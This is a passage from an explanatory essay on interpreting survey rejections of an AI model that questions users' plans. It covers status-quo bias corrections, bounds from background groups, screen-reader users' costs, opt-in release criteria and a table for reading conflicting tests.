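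Software companies face the same problem when they test a product change. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) considers a test in which half of the users shown the old version click on something, and so do half of those shown the new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have made half of the users start clicking and the other half stop. Kallus shows that information about people's backgrounds can narrow the possibilities.

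Suppose half of the people in the survey use AI assistants every day. Of these daily users, 30% reject the behaviour when it is called new and 10% when it is called current. Among everyone else, the figures are 90% and 86%. The overall figures are still 60% and 48%. But at most 30% of daily users can be rejecting the behaviour only because it is new, since only 30% reject it when it is called new. For the others, the limit is 14%, since only 14% accept it when it is called current. These limits average 22%, so the overall range shrinks from 12–52% to 12–22%. The developer may not need many groups. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) shows that dividing people into at most four groups, if they are the right ones, gives the narrowest range that the background information allows.

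### The 42% who still refuse

In the most favourable group, where people read that the behaviour was current and had a proven benefit, 42% still rejected it. Some of them may think that software should not judge their plans. Others may doubt the tests or expect the warnings to waste their time.

That last worry is reasonable. In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), novice designers worked with an AI agent that deliberately challenged their ideas. They could tag its objections, and of their 125 tags, 50.4% were "useful" and 26.4% were "not useful". An assistant can prevent some serious mistakes and still be wrong or irrelevant a quarter of the time, but the survey included only the benefit.

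Some of the 42% may also be reacting to unfamiliarity, because reading that a behaviour is current gives a person no experience of it. Someone who has never had an assistant disagree with her may find the idea just as strange under either label. A period of use would be more likely to reveal this reaction.

The developer should ask these people more questions before deciding what their refusals mean. The survey in *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) is a useful model. Respondents say whether a technology should exist and, separately, whether they would use it if it did. Someone who wouldn't use an assistant that questions her plans, but doesn't mind other people having one, would probably be satisfied with an off switch. An off switch wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks the assistant shouldn't exist. Respondents also complete a sentence saying why the technology should or shouldn't be developed, which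 could reveal worries the developer hadn't thought of.

### How the correction changes the verdict

Suppose the developer wants to report a single figure corrected for status-quo bias. In log-odds, a rejection rate of 60% is 0.41 and a rate of 48% is −0.08, so the label effect is 0.49. The verdict depends on how much of that effect the developer subtracts.

| Subtracted from 0.41 | Corrected rejection | What the figure represents |
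|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | Answers when the behaviour is new |
| 0.24 | 54% | A forecast for when neither option is current |
| 0.49 | 48% | Answers when the behaviour is current |
| 0.80 | 40% | The result of assuming a larger bias |

Subtracting the full 0.49 measured in the survey removes the behaviour's disadvantage of being new and also gives it the advantage of being current. If the two effects are equally strong, each accounts for about half of the 0.49. Removing only the disadvantage leaves 54% against the behaviour, still a majority. The developer can turn that majority into a minority by also giving the behaviour the advantage that the old one had.

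The 0.80 has even less support, because it doesn't come from this survey. A developer could defend it by pointing to published research. In the investment and college-job problems that Xiao and colleagues repeated, presenting an option as the status quo instead of as a change multiplied the odds of choosing it by between 1.66 and 4.88, a label effect of 0.51 to 1.59 in log-odds. Subtracting the smallest effect would give 47% against the behaviour, and subtracting the largest would give 24%. The car-colour problem would justify hardly any correction. A developer that can pick the study after seeing the votes can reach almost any verdict, so it should fix the correction beforehand.

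### A small group with a particular reason to object

Eighty of the 1,000 people use screen readers, which read the contents of a screen aloud. Of the 40 who read that the behaviour was new, 30 rejected it (75%), as did 29 of the 40 who read that it was current (72.5%). The label effect in this group is only 2.5 points, which might suggest that screen-reader users don't share everyone else's bias.

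The survey can't support that conclusion. The margin of error for screen-reader users is about 19 points either way, so the true effect could be anything from 17 points in the opposite direction to 22 points in the expected one, a range that includes both zero and the 12 points found in the whole sample. The statistics blog Data Colada warns against concluding that two effects differ just because one is statistically significant and the other isn't. The developer should compare the effects directly. The label effect among the other 920 people is 12.8 points, which is 10.3 points larger than among screen-reader users, but the margin of error on that difference is about 20 points. The developer would need to survey about 800 screen-reader users to measure the effect among them as precisely as in the full survey.

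The survey does show that these users reject the behaviour more often. Across both labels, 59 of the 80 did so (74%), compared with 52% of everyone else. The margin of error on this 21-point gap is about 10 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. However, the 80 answers are not enough to establish whether status-quo bias contributes to the group's objections.

Interviews could help explain the gap. Kodandaram, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Noise*, interviewed 14 blind people who regularly use AI tools and online forums to solve computer problems. Sighted people can skim a long reply, but screen-reader users have to listen to it in order and often replay parts. One participant said, "A giant block of text is almost impossible to skim." In *Say It My Way* (2026), a study of blind people asking an AI about images, the AI's median reply was 242 words in the laboratory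 and 160 in everyday use.

If a screen reader speaks 200 words a minute, a 60-word warning takes 18 seconds, and thirty a day take nine minutes. A sighted user could skip most of them at a glance. The same behaviour therefore takes a screen-reader user more time, and refusing it for that reason isn't a bias.

Fourteen interviews can't show how common this reason is, and Kodandaram and colleagues didn't ask about an assistant that criticises people's plans. Their participants might welcome a short warning, since nine of the 14 wanted AI tools to be open about their limitations. Ten preferred structured, step-by-step replies over long paragraphs. The developer could therefore test a one-sentence warning under its own heading, so that screen-reader users could skip it.

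### Choosing what to release

The developer judges that wrongly dismissing the objections would be about as harmful as wrongly deferring to them. Under the cost rule, it should then dismiss them only if it is more than 50% sure that nothing but bias supports them. The survey doesn't justify that much confidence. Using the narrower range from people's backgrounds, at most 22% of people reject the behaviour only when it is called new, which is 37% of the 60% who reject it under that label. Some of that 22% may have made a reasonable inference from the label rather than shown bias. The 37% leaves out any familiarity bias that the label didn't reveal, so it isn't a limit on every kind of bias, but the developer would need evidence of that further bias before counting it.

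Each unwanted warning takes screen-reader users longer to get through, so the developer judges that wrongly dismissing a sound objection from them would be three times as bad as wrongly deferring to a biased one. This raises the threshold to 75%, but the developer has no useful estimate of bias in this group.

Some people want the behaviour, so the developer releases it as an option that users can turn on, with short warnings that are easy to skip. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) provides some support for leaving the choice to users. In the study, 24 people did short writing tasks with chatbots that deliberately made them work harder. One chatbot replied only with questions that challenged the user's assumptions, and another made users draft their own answer before it replied. All six designs took people longer and increased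 their workload, but also gave them a stronger sense that the writing was their own. The same design could help or obstruct people depending on their goals and ways of working. The study was small and did not test the proposed warning.

Because the assistant without warnings remains the default, low uptake could just be inertia. The developer should ask a random sample of new users to choose, with neither option preselected. It should also recruit volunteers for a trial, including several hundred screen-reader users, and randomly assign half the volunteers to use the warnings for a month while the rest wait. Everyone should be free to switch the warnings off at any time.

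Letting users switch off warnings also doesn't protect other people. If a landlord asks for help with an unlawful eviction notice, the tenant bears the consequences but has no say in whether the landlord sees a warning. The developer may therefore keep warnings on for plans that could seriously harm someone else, even if most users object.

Before the release, the developer writes down which results would change its decision:

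- It will turn the warnings on by default if at least 60% of new users choose them and at least 60% of the people who tried them keep them. Screen-reader users must meet the second condition separately, and people who leave the trial count as not keeping the warnings.
- It will withdraw the warnings if users mark more than half of them as useless, or if an independent review finds that they put people off good plans more often than they prevent mistakes.
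- It will reconsider offering them at all if the follow-up questions reveal a sound objection to their existing, such as evidence that managers are forcing employees to use them.

### When the tests disagree

The tests often give conflicting results because they measure different things. The explanations below are the ones to check first.

| Conflicting results | What they suggest |
|---|---|
| People give the same answers a week later, but calling the behaviour current changes the results | A settled habit, or a belief that current behaviours work better |
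| People reject both more and fewer warnings, but prefer the same number whichever is called current | The present number may really suit them |
| Proof of a benefit doesn't change a person's answer, but all her reasons are practical | She doubts the proof, has other practical worries, or holds a principle she finds hard to explain |
| Complaints fade after a month, but many people switch back when they can | Some had resigned themselves to the new version |
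| A person says the behaviour should exist but wouldn't use it | A preference about her own assistant, which an off switch would satisfy |
| A person says it shouldn't exist but would use it | An objection to the practice as a whole, perhaps with little choice about using it |
| The label effect is clear in the full sample but not in a small group | Probably too few people in the group to tell |
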